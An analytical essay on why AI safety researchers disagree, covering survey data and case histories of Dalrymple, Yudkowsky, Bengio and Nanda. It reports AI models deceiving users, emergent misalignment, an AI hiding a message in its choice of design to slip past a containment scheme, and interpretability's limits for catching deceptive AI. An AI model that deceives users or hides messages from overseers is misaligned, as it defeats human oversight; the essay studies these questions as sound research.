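With so few ratings, it is possible to work out the individual answers from the mean and variance. For the importance of verifiable architectures, only two sets of ratings fit. In both, seven or eight of the 12 people gave the top mark, three or four gave a 1 or a 2, and nobody gave a 3. For tractability, only one set fits, with five people giving a 5, one a 4, two a 3, one a 2 and three a 1. The middling tractability average of 3.33 therefore comes mostly from people with strong and opposite opinions.

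Respondents rated only the categories that matched their own expertise. The 12 people who disagreed about verifiable architectures had all chosen the category for theoretical foundations and provable safety, and those who disagreed about features and circuits had chosen interpretability. Both disagreements were therefore among people who work on the same subject, whereas a dispute between the two traditions would probably divide people who work on proof from people who work on networks. The respondents may still have come to their subjects from different traditions, but O'Brien and colleagues asked only for broad fields such as machine learning or computer science, so the answers can't settle this.

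The disagreement about guaranteed safe AI also seems to be more about the particular plan than about proof. Formal verification in general had a similar average for importance but was not among the ten most disputed areas. Similarly, specialists agreed strongly on the value of checking whether interpretability methods work (variance 0.44) but disagreed about one of the main methods. The debate between Nora Ammann and Zac Hatfield-Dodds fits this pattern. Both wanted to use proof for software, but they disagreed about whether anyone could build a good enough model of the world.

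The definition of tractability probably hurt the proof-based proposals. The UK programme built on guaranteed safe AI had a budget of £59 million, so someone who thought the plan was sound might still doubt that $10 million would make much difference. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put expensive, long-term research at a disadvantage, and that with so few responses the results are only a rough guide.

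### Safety researchers and other AI experts

Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compared safety researchers with others working in AI. Its 111 respondents, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

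| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers were both the most worried group and the most confident in existing methods. This makes sense if worry depends mainly on how powerful people expect neural networks to become. If it came mainly from a symbolic researcher's low opinion of networks, one would expect the most worried group to be the least confident. One of Field's respondents wrote that neural techniques would never lead to AGI but that it would be inappropriate to let one directly control a vehicle. This person distrusted networks but did not expect them to become powerful enough to be alarming.

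The comparison involves very few safety researchers, though. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one seventh (3.57 is 25/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. People who choose such a programme probably already expect powerful AI soon and worry about it, so the two beliefs could appear together because of who applied.

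Across the whole sample, Field found two clusters of opinion. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The statement that existing methods can produce AGI belonged to neither cluster. While 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 27 percent agreed with the statement about existing methods, so at least half must have agreed with the first but not the second.

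Field therefore found a division like the one between LeCun and Hinton, two connectionists who disagree about whether people can stay in control of very intelligent systems, rather than the old one between symbolic and connectionist researchers.

Field's explanation is that many sceptics have not come across the relevant research. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their concern could have led to their familiarity with the term.

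Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts. One was by Russell, and another was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The texts were assigned at random, so any difference in how opinions changed afterwards would have been good evidence that the texts caused it. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no clear difference between the texts. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need better information, because respondents read for a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

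### What citations can show

Citation studies use the citations in researchers' papers, so they avoid the weakness of relying on self-report, as surveys do. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières's map groups authors who are cited by the same papers. It is good evidence that symbolic and connectionist communities existed and largely drew on different work.

But a paper that criticizes Hinton and LeCun links the two on the map as strongly as one that praises them. The map also covers AI research as a whole, so it does not show whether people in the two groups made different claims about safety.

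O'Brien and colleagues drew on earlier literature reviews to sort safety research into 20 categories by problem and method. Their category for provable safety includes the guaranteed safe AI paper, which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, along with work on formal verification, decision theory and control theory. A connectionist's proposal and a logician's can therefore fall into the same category, so counting its papers would reveal little about researchers' allegiances.

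To connect the two kinds of map, someone could score each safety paper by how its references divide between the two traditions. A paper with 12 references to authors in the symbolic group and four to authors in the connectionist group would get a symbolic score of 0.75. They could then check whether higher scores go with more pessimism about verifying neural networks. But a paper about proof has to cite logicians whatever its authors think of neural networks, so the score would partly measure the topic. A better study would score what the authors published before they wrote about safety, and compare only papers that discuss the same kind of system and use "verify" in the same sense.

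### Why a correlation fits every explanation

Even a strong correlation would leave open whether allegiance shaped people's views, people chose a tradition that suited their views, or the technical facts explain the pattern. Suppose a survey found that 70 of 100 researchers trained in symbolic AI doubted that anyone could verify a large neural network, but only 30 of 100 trained in connectionism did. One would need to know what they thought before their training:

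| Doubters before training (symbolic group / connectionist group) | Doubters now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 | Something about joining a tradition changed their views |
| 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | People chose a tradition that suited their views |

A survey taken at one time fills only the middle column. To fill in the rest, researchers would have to question students before they chose a supervisor and again several years later. Even then, a change in their views might come from the evidence each group had encountered rather than from loyalty to the group.

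The technical facts could produce the same figures of 70 and 30 if the symbolic researchers were thinking of a proof about a chatbot and the connectionists were thinking of tests on an image classifier. A better questionnaire would specify one network, one property and one kind of evidence.

A third characteristic, such as gender, could also explain a correlation. In the NLP survey, 65 percent of women and 42 percent of men thought linguistic structure was necessary, while 37 percent of women and 58 percent of men thought language models could understand language. With yes-or-no answers, these differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.04 between the two opinions, roughly a tenth of the −0.38 that Michael and colleagues found, so gender is not the main reason for the link. Nobody can run the same check on researchers' traditions until a survey includes a question about them.

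An experiment like Field's could provide better evidence about the cause. Researchers from both traditions could estimate how likely a given verification method is to work, read a new result chosen at random, either a success or a failure, and then estimate again. If symbolic researchers changed their estimates a lot after a failure with neural networks and hardly at all after a success, while connectionists did the reverse, that would be the double standard expected from allegiance. The evidence would be weaker if the two groups had started with different knowledge of the method, since a result that surprises one person may already be familiar to another.

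## Case histories: researchers who changed their minds

David Dalrymple, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda have all publicly changed their minds about how to make AI safe, but none switched between the symbolic and connectionist traditions. They changed their estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive, how well people could understand or control it, and whether governments would cooperate. Only Dalrymple also came to rely on a kind of evidence he had previously distrusted. Training and temperament change little during such a shift, so they cannot explain it alone.

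### Dalrymple's earlier views

Dalrymple has changed his mind twice about whether very intelligent machines will also be good. In 1999, at age eight, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that they would be. In *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written dialogue with an interviewer called tutor vals, he recalls still saying so in 2012. He wrote that year that he was not worried about AI risk because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values of their own accord.

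Programs that play the board game Go ended this optimism. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. Dalrymple says in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this convinced him a machine could become dangerously capable without learning anything from people, including their values.

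He then spent some time in Oxford's philosophy faculty, looking for a way to train machines to be wise. He could not work out how to turn wisdom into a loss function, the quantity that training reduces, so he went back to formal methods and containment. In December 2022, under his online name, davidad, he published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that became Safeguarded AI. He thought the plan would take five to ten years, and he said that Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, thought it would take 30 to 60. That year, Dalrymple put the chance of an AI catastrophe at more than 70 percent.

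### Containment without coordination

Dalrymple still thinks verified containment is technically feasible. In the interview, he says engineers could build a container that a superintelligent system would not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years. They would use it only for problems with a single correct answer, a limit he admits is quite restrictive.

Ordinary engineering problems have many acceptable answers, so Dalrymple would add tiebreakers. Suppose someone asks for a face mask that filters well and costs less than a dollar, and 1,024 designs qualify. The AI could hide a 10-bit message in its choice of design, because 2^10 = 1,024. To prevent this, the engineers ask for the lightest of these designs, then the smoothest of the lightest, and so on through perhaps 50 criteria, until the AI can prove that only one design is left and so has no choice in which to hide a message. Dalrymple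 guesses that tasks producing 5 to 12 percent of GDP could take this form.

He no longer hopes that everyone with enough computing power will agree to use such containers. He campaigned for international governance at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but now thinks that powerful AI will spread whatever governments do. He cites the progress of models that anyone can download, and a Reuters report from late 2025 on a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on advanced chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that even a credible chance of that effort succeeding makes a general slowdown a bad bet for the countries involved.

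Dalrymple's growing confidence in AI is part of this argument. If a government thinks that racing ahead carries a 3 percent risk of disaster from its own AI, while stopping carries a 10 percent risk that a rival will cheat and gain a decisive advantage, it will probably race. If it put the first risk at 50 percent, it would probably stop, and Dalrymple agrees that coordination would be easy if everyone believed the danger was that high. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public, because they could go on competing in everything else.

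He has a new use for proof. He now expects many trustworthy AIs to exist alongside some dangerous ones, and wants the trustworthy ones to be able to prove things to each other so they can form a defensive coalition. He sees almost no danger of a majority turning against the group if 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of turning on a given day. That is correct if the chances are independent, since the probability that at least 11 turn on the same day is then about 2 in 10^28. But if all 20 are copies of one model with the same flaw, they could all turn together, and the probability could be as high as one in 1,000.

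Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised this problem. Dalrymple replied that the AIs should have different instructions and, ideally, come from different companies. That would help, though different companies' models may still have similar flaws if they are trained on similar text with similar methods.

### Why Dalrymple came to trust trained networks

Dalrymple gives two main reasons for his optimism. One is a set of experiments on emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including praise for Hitler. Dalrymple infers that networks represent something like a single scale from evil to good, so that training in one area moves the model's whole character along it. He thinks a model's position on that scale depends on the average goodness of everything it learns from,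 weighted by influence.

Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose human writing supplies 80 percent of the influence and scores +0.1, because people are slightly good on average. Training on written principles supplies 10 percent and scores +0.6, and training to pass automatic tests supplies 10 percent and scores −0.5, because it sometimes rewards cheating. The average is

(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × −0.5) = +0.09

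If a developer raises the share of test-passing to 40 percent and cuts human writing to 50 percent, the average falls to −0.09.

Dalrymple thinks something like this happened to OpenAI's o3, which he calls "really a pathological liar". He expects companies to correct these mistakes because customers don't want a product that deceives them. He urges developers to stop rewarding models just for passing automatic checks, and tells them they can cite him as "the most formal verification of the formal verification guys". He would rather have a model judge its own attempts against written principles, though he says rewarding machine-checked proofs may still be all right.

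The experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that one scale captures everything important about a model's character or that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad. Anthropic's researchers found that some alignment training carries over to new situations but much of it does not, which suggests a more complicated picture than Dalrymple's.

His other reason is his own conversations with models. Since GPT-2, he has asked himself whether each new language model was becoming wise. His answer was no until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be heading in the right direction. He found that they helped him make progress on questions about morality that he had abandoned at Oxford. But he considers Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps backwards.

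By January 2026 he put the risk at 5 to 8 percent, which he called unacceptable in his dialogue with tutor vals. In the podcast interview later that year, he put it below 5 percent.

### What the 5 percent covers

Dalrymple divides the remaining risk into five parts of about 1 percent each. The first is the chance that he is wrong to think advanced AI tends towards wisdom. Solar farms might crowd out the land people need for food, someone might use AI to make a devastating biological weapon, or a country might attack with a military AI that it wrongly believes will win. Finally, two powerful coalitions that are mostly good but prone to violence might go to war.

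This total leaves out some outcomes that many people would call catastrophic. Dalrymple is certain that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, and does not think this is necessarily bad. He also sees a 20 or 30 percent chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power. His definition helps explain why he could sound alarmed in the same month as the written dialogues. Milmo (2026), in the Guardian's *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*, quotes his warning that AI will outcompete people in the areas they need to dominate to keep control of their civilisation. Someone who considers that loss of control catastrophic could accept all his forecasts and put the risk close to 100 percent.

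It is also surprising that he allots only about one percentage point to being wrong about wisdom, since he has changed his mind about it twice. However, he does not think humanity is behaving sensibly. If countries could coordinate, he would have them pause for about 12 years, which he thinks might reduce the risk to 2 percent.

### Evidence that he cannot transfer

Dalrymple admits that other people cannot check his most important evidence. According to the podcast's machine-generated transcript, he called it "so empirical as opposed to rigorous that I can't even transfer the evidence". He thinks it is reasonable for his own experience to convince him, but says listeners would be wrong to change their minds because of his confidence.

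He had earlier argued differently. When he explained to ARIA in November 2025 why Safeguarded AI was being redirected, he cited METR's public measurements, which showed that the last four or five leading models had exceeded expectations. He has no comparable measurements of wisdom, and he told Gabriel Alfour in another January dialogue that question-and-answer tests do not capture it at all.

A fall from 70 to 5 percent takes the odds of catastrophe from 7:3 to 1:19, a factor of about 44. For the conversations alone to justify that change, wise answers would have to be about 44 times as likely if AI is heading for a good outcome as if it is heading for a catastrophe. But a dangerous model trained on most of the philosophy and scripture ever written might also sound wise. If it did so half the time, the conversations could at most halve the odds, lowering 70 percent only to 54. Dalrymple has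 other evidence, including the training experiments, so the conversations don't have to account for the whole change, but they still seem to have influenced him a great deal.

Dalrymple says that he and Andrew Critch, a researcher with similar views on morality, both put the risk above 70 percent in 2022. He says Critch's estimate has since dropped below 50 percent, partly because of their discussions. Critch is still not nearly as optimistic as Dalrymple, and worries more that people will fail to coordinate.

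### Alfour's dissent

Alfour, who campaigns for slowing AI development, challenged Dalrymple (known as davidad) in the dialogue *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good*. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all discover because it fits the world so well. Dalrymple believes that goodness is one, and that leading models learned it between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Alfour doubts that anyone, human or machine, has discovered such a concept. If morality were like calculating integrals, he would expect people to have solved whole classes of moral problems by now and to agree on a definition. Dalrymple replied that mathematicians found the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. He also compared morality to physics, where nobody has reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity but most physicists assume that an answer exists. These comparisons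 show that a correct answer can exist despite disagreement, but not that language models have found it.

Alfour and Dalrymple also disagreed about the models' behaviour. Alfour said they regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, but blamed this on their training in coding tasks and on the hostile instructions companies give them. He compared them to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a student who makes mistakes is usually not trying to deceive anyone.

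Alfour's most personal objection was that people's minds adapt to whatever they spend time with, and that being intelligent doesn't prevent this. People who find nothing meaningful in a chatbot stop using it, so those who talk to it for thousands of hours are not a random sample. Dalrymple largely conceded this. In late 2024 he had advised people against such conversations, and he said he would have stayed away himself if he had cared only about his own "epistemic integrity". But he thought it was more important to understand the models during a dangerous period, and he wanted some people to avoid them as a precaution.

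Alfour said he would value impressions if they came from putting models in many real moral situations and recording whether the models acted well. Such a record would let other people check Dalrymple's judgement. Dalrymple predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would have dissolved by 2032, but the two did not agree on how to score the prediction.

They did agree about critical systems. Dalrymple said he would not trust language models in them without formal verification tools, which he was still working on.

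### Vendrov's dilemma

Ivan Vendrov, who writes on LessWrong, found the dialogue strange enough to deserve more discussion. He saw two possibilities. If Dalrymple is wrong, language models have convinced one of the people who best understood the danger that the models are safe, and the field should keep a "strategic reserve" of safety researchers who never talk to them. If Dalrymple is right, technical alignment is basically solved, and the remaining task is to scale up the good models quickly and help them work together. Vendrov did not expect conclusive evidence either way, so he thought researchers would have to allow for both. He later accepted that his summary did not fairly represent Dalrymple's position.

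Dalrymple could also have misread the models without their meaning to mislead him, for example because companies train them to give answers that people like. And even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the work is finished. He distinguishes a model that has learned what goodness is from one that acts on it reliably, even when someone is trying to corrupt it. He thinks today's models are on course to become the second kind but aren't there yet, and that people still need to keep them on course and catch their mistakes.

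### Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Yudkowsky used to believe something close to what Dalrymple believes now. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe.

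Dalrymple thinks this is still their main disagreement. As a moral realist, he believes some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and he expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover them. He says Yudkowsky expects such a machine to pursue whatever goals it has and to defeat any gentler rivals. Dalrymple admits that they have not discussed it for many years. The disagreement has no obvious connection to either tradition of AI, since people can hold either view about a machine made of rules or of neurons.

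MIRI's pessimism grew as deep learning succeeded. After several years of mainly theoretical work, the institute began a more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this effort had "largely failed". By late 2021 Yudkowsky was describing the situation as "incredibly grim". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some staff more than they had expected, and made them think it more plausible that developers could build world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In late 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how long artificial general intelligence would take to arrive, and their median answer was nine years.

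In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that people should find ways to make themselves smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, before attempting technical alignment at all.

Pessimism about research was only part of the reason. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, partly because of statements from Hinton and Bengio. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the institute had become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about international agreements. Over the next two years Dalrymple, by contrast, lost hope in agreements and became more hopeful about the models. They were all watching the same industry, so the progress of neural networks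 does not by itself lead to one conclusion about safety.

Yudkowsky continued to insist that people understand a mind before they build it. The success of neural networks gave him much more reason for alarm, because powerful AI was arriving in a form that nobody understood. This explains his growing pessimism better than loyalty to symbolic AI, which he had never expected to work.

A less flattering explanation is that researchers whose own programme has failed may too readily conclude that no one can solve the problem. One commenter on MIRI's announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar starting points. The commenter thought this was far too few to show that the problem was hopeless, and compared them to physicists in the late 1800s who kept searching for the ether, a substance that does not exist, because they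 shared a mistaken assumption. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, also dissented. She thought that the institute could contribute more through research in the longer term, particularly technical work to support regulation.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio spent decades making neural networks work and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Hinton and LeCun. He signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety, but catastrophic risk did not become a main subject of his work until 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his forecast. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that people had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he now believed it could arrive within two decades, or even a few years. By then he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

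Bengio changed his mind in those months about how much time was left, though networks had not become harder to verify. A weakness that seems tolerable in a distant technology can look urgent when that technology is nearly here. He went on to co-write the guaranteed safe AI paper and to design Scientist AI, whose warnings about risk are meant to come with mathematical guarantees.

Bengio remained a connectionist. In a 2019 debate with Gary Marcus, he had argued that networks could learn to reason step by step without a separate symbolic system. His safety proposals also rely on trained networks, and they draw on generative flow networks, a method his group introduced in 2021, before he changed his mind. The method trains a network to produce each possible answer with a probability proportional to its score. If three theories score 6, 3 and 1, the network should propose them 60, 30 and 10 percent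 of the time. Bengio's group first used the method to propose molecules, but it also suits a system that has to track several theories at once. Like Marcus, Russell and LeCun, he recommends a remedy that grew out of his earlier research.

In an August 2023 essay, Bengio also wrote that AI researchers find it emotionally hard to accept that their field may be dangerous, because it means questioning their own role and the value of their work. This is unusually good evidence that attachment can delay a change of mind, since he was describing a bias in people like himself and had little to gain by doing so. But the attachment he described was to AI research in general, so a researcher who had spent a career on expert systems might feel it too.

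### Neel Nanda

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, began with evidence that people could understand a network completely. He worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic. In 2023, he and his colleagues published an explanation of how a very small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network had found a method that few people would think of. It represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face with 113 hours. Given a and b, it computes the sines and cosines of their angles, combines them with standard trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score of

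cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k, then adds the scores. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so each cosine is exactly 1. A wrong answer may do fairly well for one value of k but will do badly for others. In the example, 100 + 50 − 37 = 113, so 37 gets the highest total.

The researchers confirmed this explanation by removing parts of the network's computation and checking that its performance changed as they predicted. It was reasonable to hope that something similar would work for larger models, but by 2025 Nanda had largely given up that hope. In a May essay he argued that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive AI, and in an interview that September he said that the most ambitious version of the field, which he had once dreamed of, was probably dead.

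He gave technical reasons, including his team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Every method also left part of a model's activity unexplained, and that part could hide deception. He concluded that people should combine interpretability with other safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, and not expect near-certainty from any of them.

Nanda continued to study trained networks and thought interpretability could still be very useful. He had become less confident in one way of verifying those networks, but no more sympathetic to symbolic AI or formal proof.

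### How the four changes compare

| | Tradition before and after | Estimate that changed | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Learned systems checked by explicit models and proof, now with much more trust in what networks learn | Good AI seems easier to build, and international coordination harder | Conversations with models, training experiments, China's chip programme |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | Neither | A technical solution in time seems less likely, and an international agreement somewhat more likely | Failed research, GPT-4, public reaction |
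| Bengio | Connectionist | Human-level AI seems much closer | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Nanda | Connectionist | Complete understanding of a network seems much less achievable | His team's experiments |

Dalrymple came closest to switching traditions. In 2022 he wanted to contain networks because he did not trust them, and he now hopes that their own values will do much to keep them safe. But his plans already relied on advanced networks to write models and proofs, and he still wants proof for critical systems. Bengio moved towards proof while remaining a connectionist, so each man moved part of the way towards the other's original position.

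Nanda revised only his estimate of tractability, and of the four, he alone was persuaded mainly by experiments on verification itself. MIRI also revised its estimate, but the failure of its own research is weaker evidence about what others could achieve. Bengio responded to a demonstration of what networks could do, which made the safety question more pressing but didn't answer it. Dalrymple cited some published experiments and evidence that nobody else can examine. None of them mentioned a new theorem about what people can or cannot prove about neural networks.

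Four cases cannot show how common any of these patterns is. All four are well known because the researchers changed their minds publicly, and someone who quietly became a little less worried would leave no such record. None of them began by building expert systems, so their cases don't show how someone with a strong symbolic allegiance responds when networks succeed. Other things changed along with their opinions. Bengio founded an organisation to pursue his new ideas, and Dalrymple gave up running a research programme.

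People also explained their reasons afterwards, and they tend to remember events as neater than they were. In the podcast interview, Dalrymple says specifically that AlphaGo Zero, not the original AlphaGo, changed his mind. In his dialogue with tutor vals a few months earlier, he had named AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, which came more than a year before AlphaGo Zero. The difference matters because his explanation depends on the later program having learned nothing from people. He may have begun to worry after the first program and found his best argument in the second. If so, he discovered part of the reason he now gives after his mind had begun to change.
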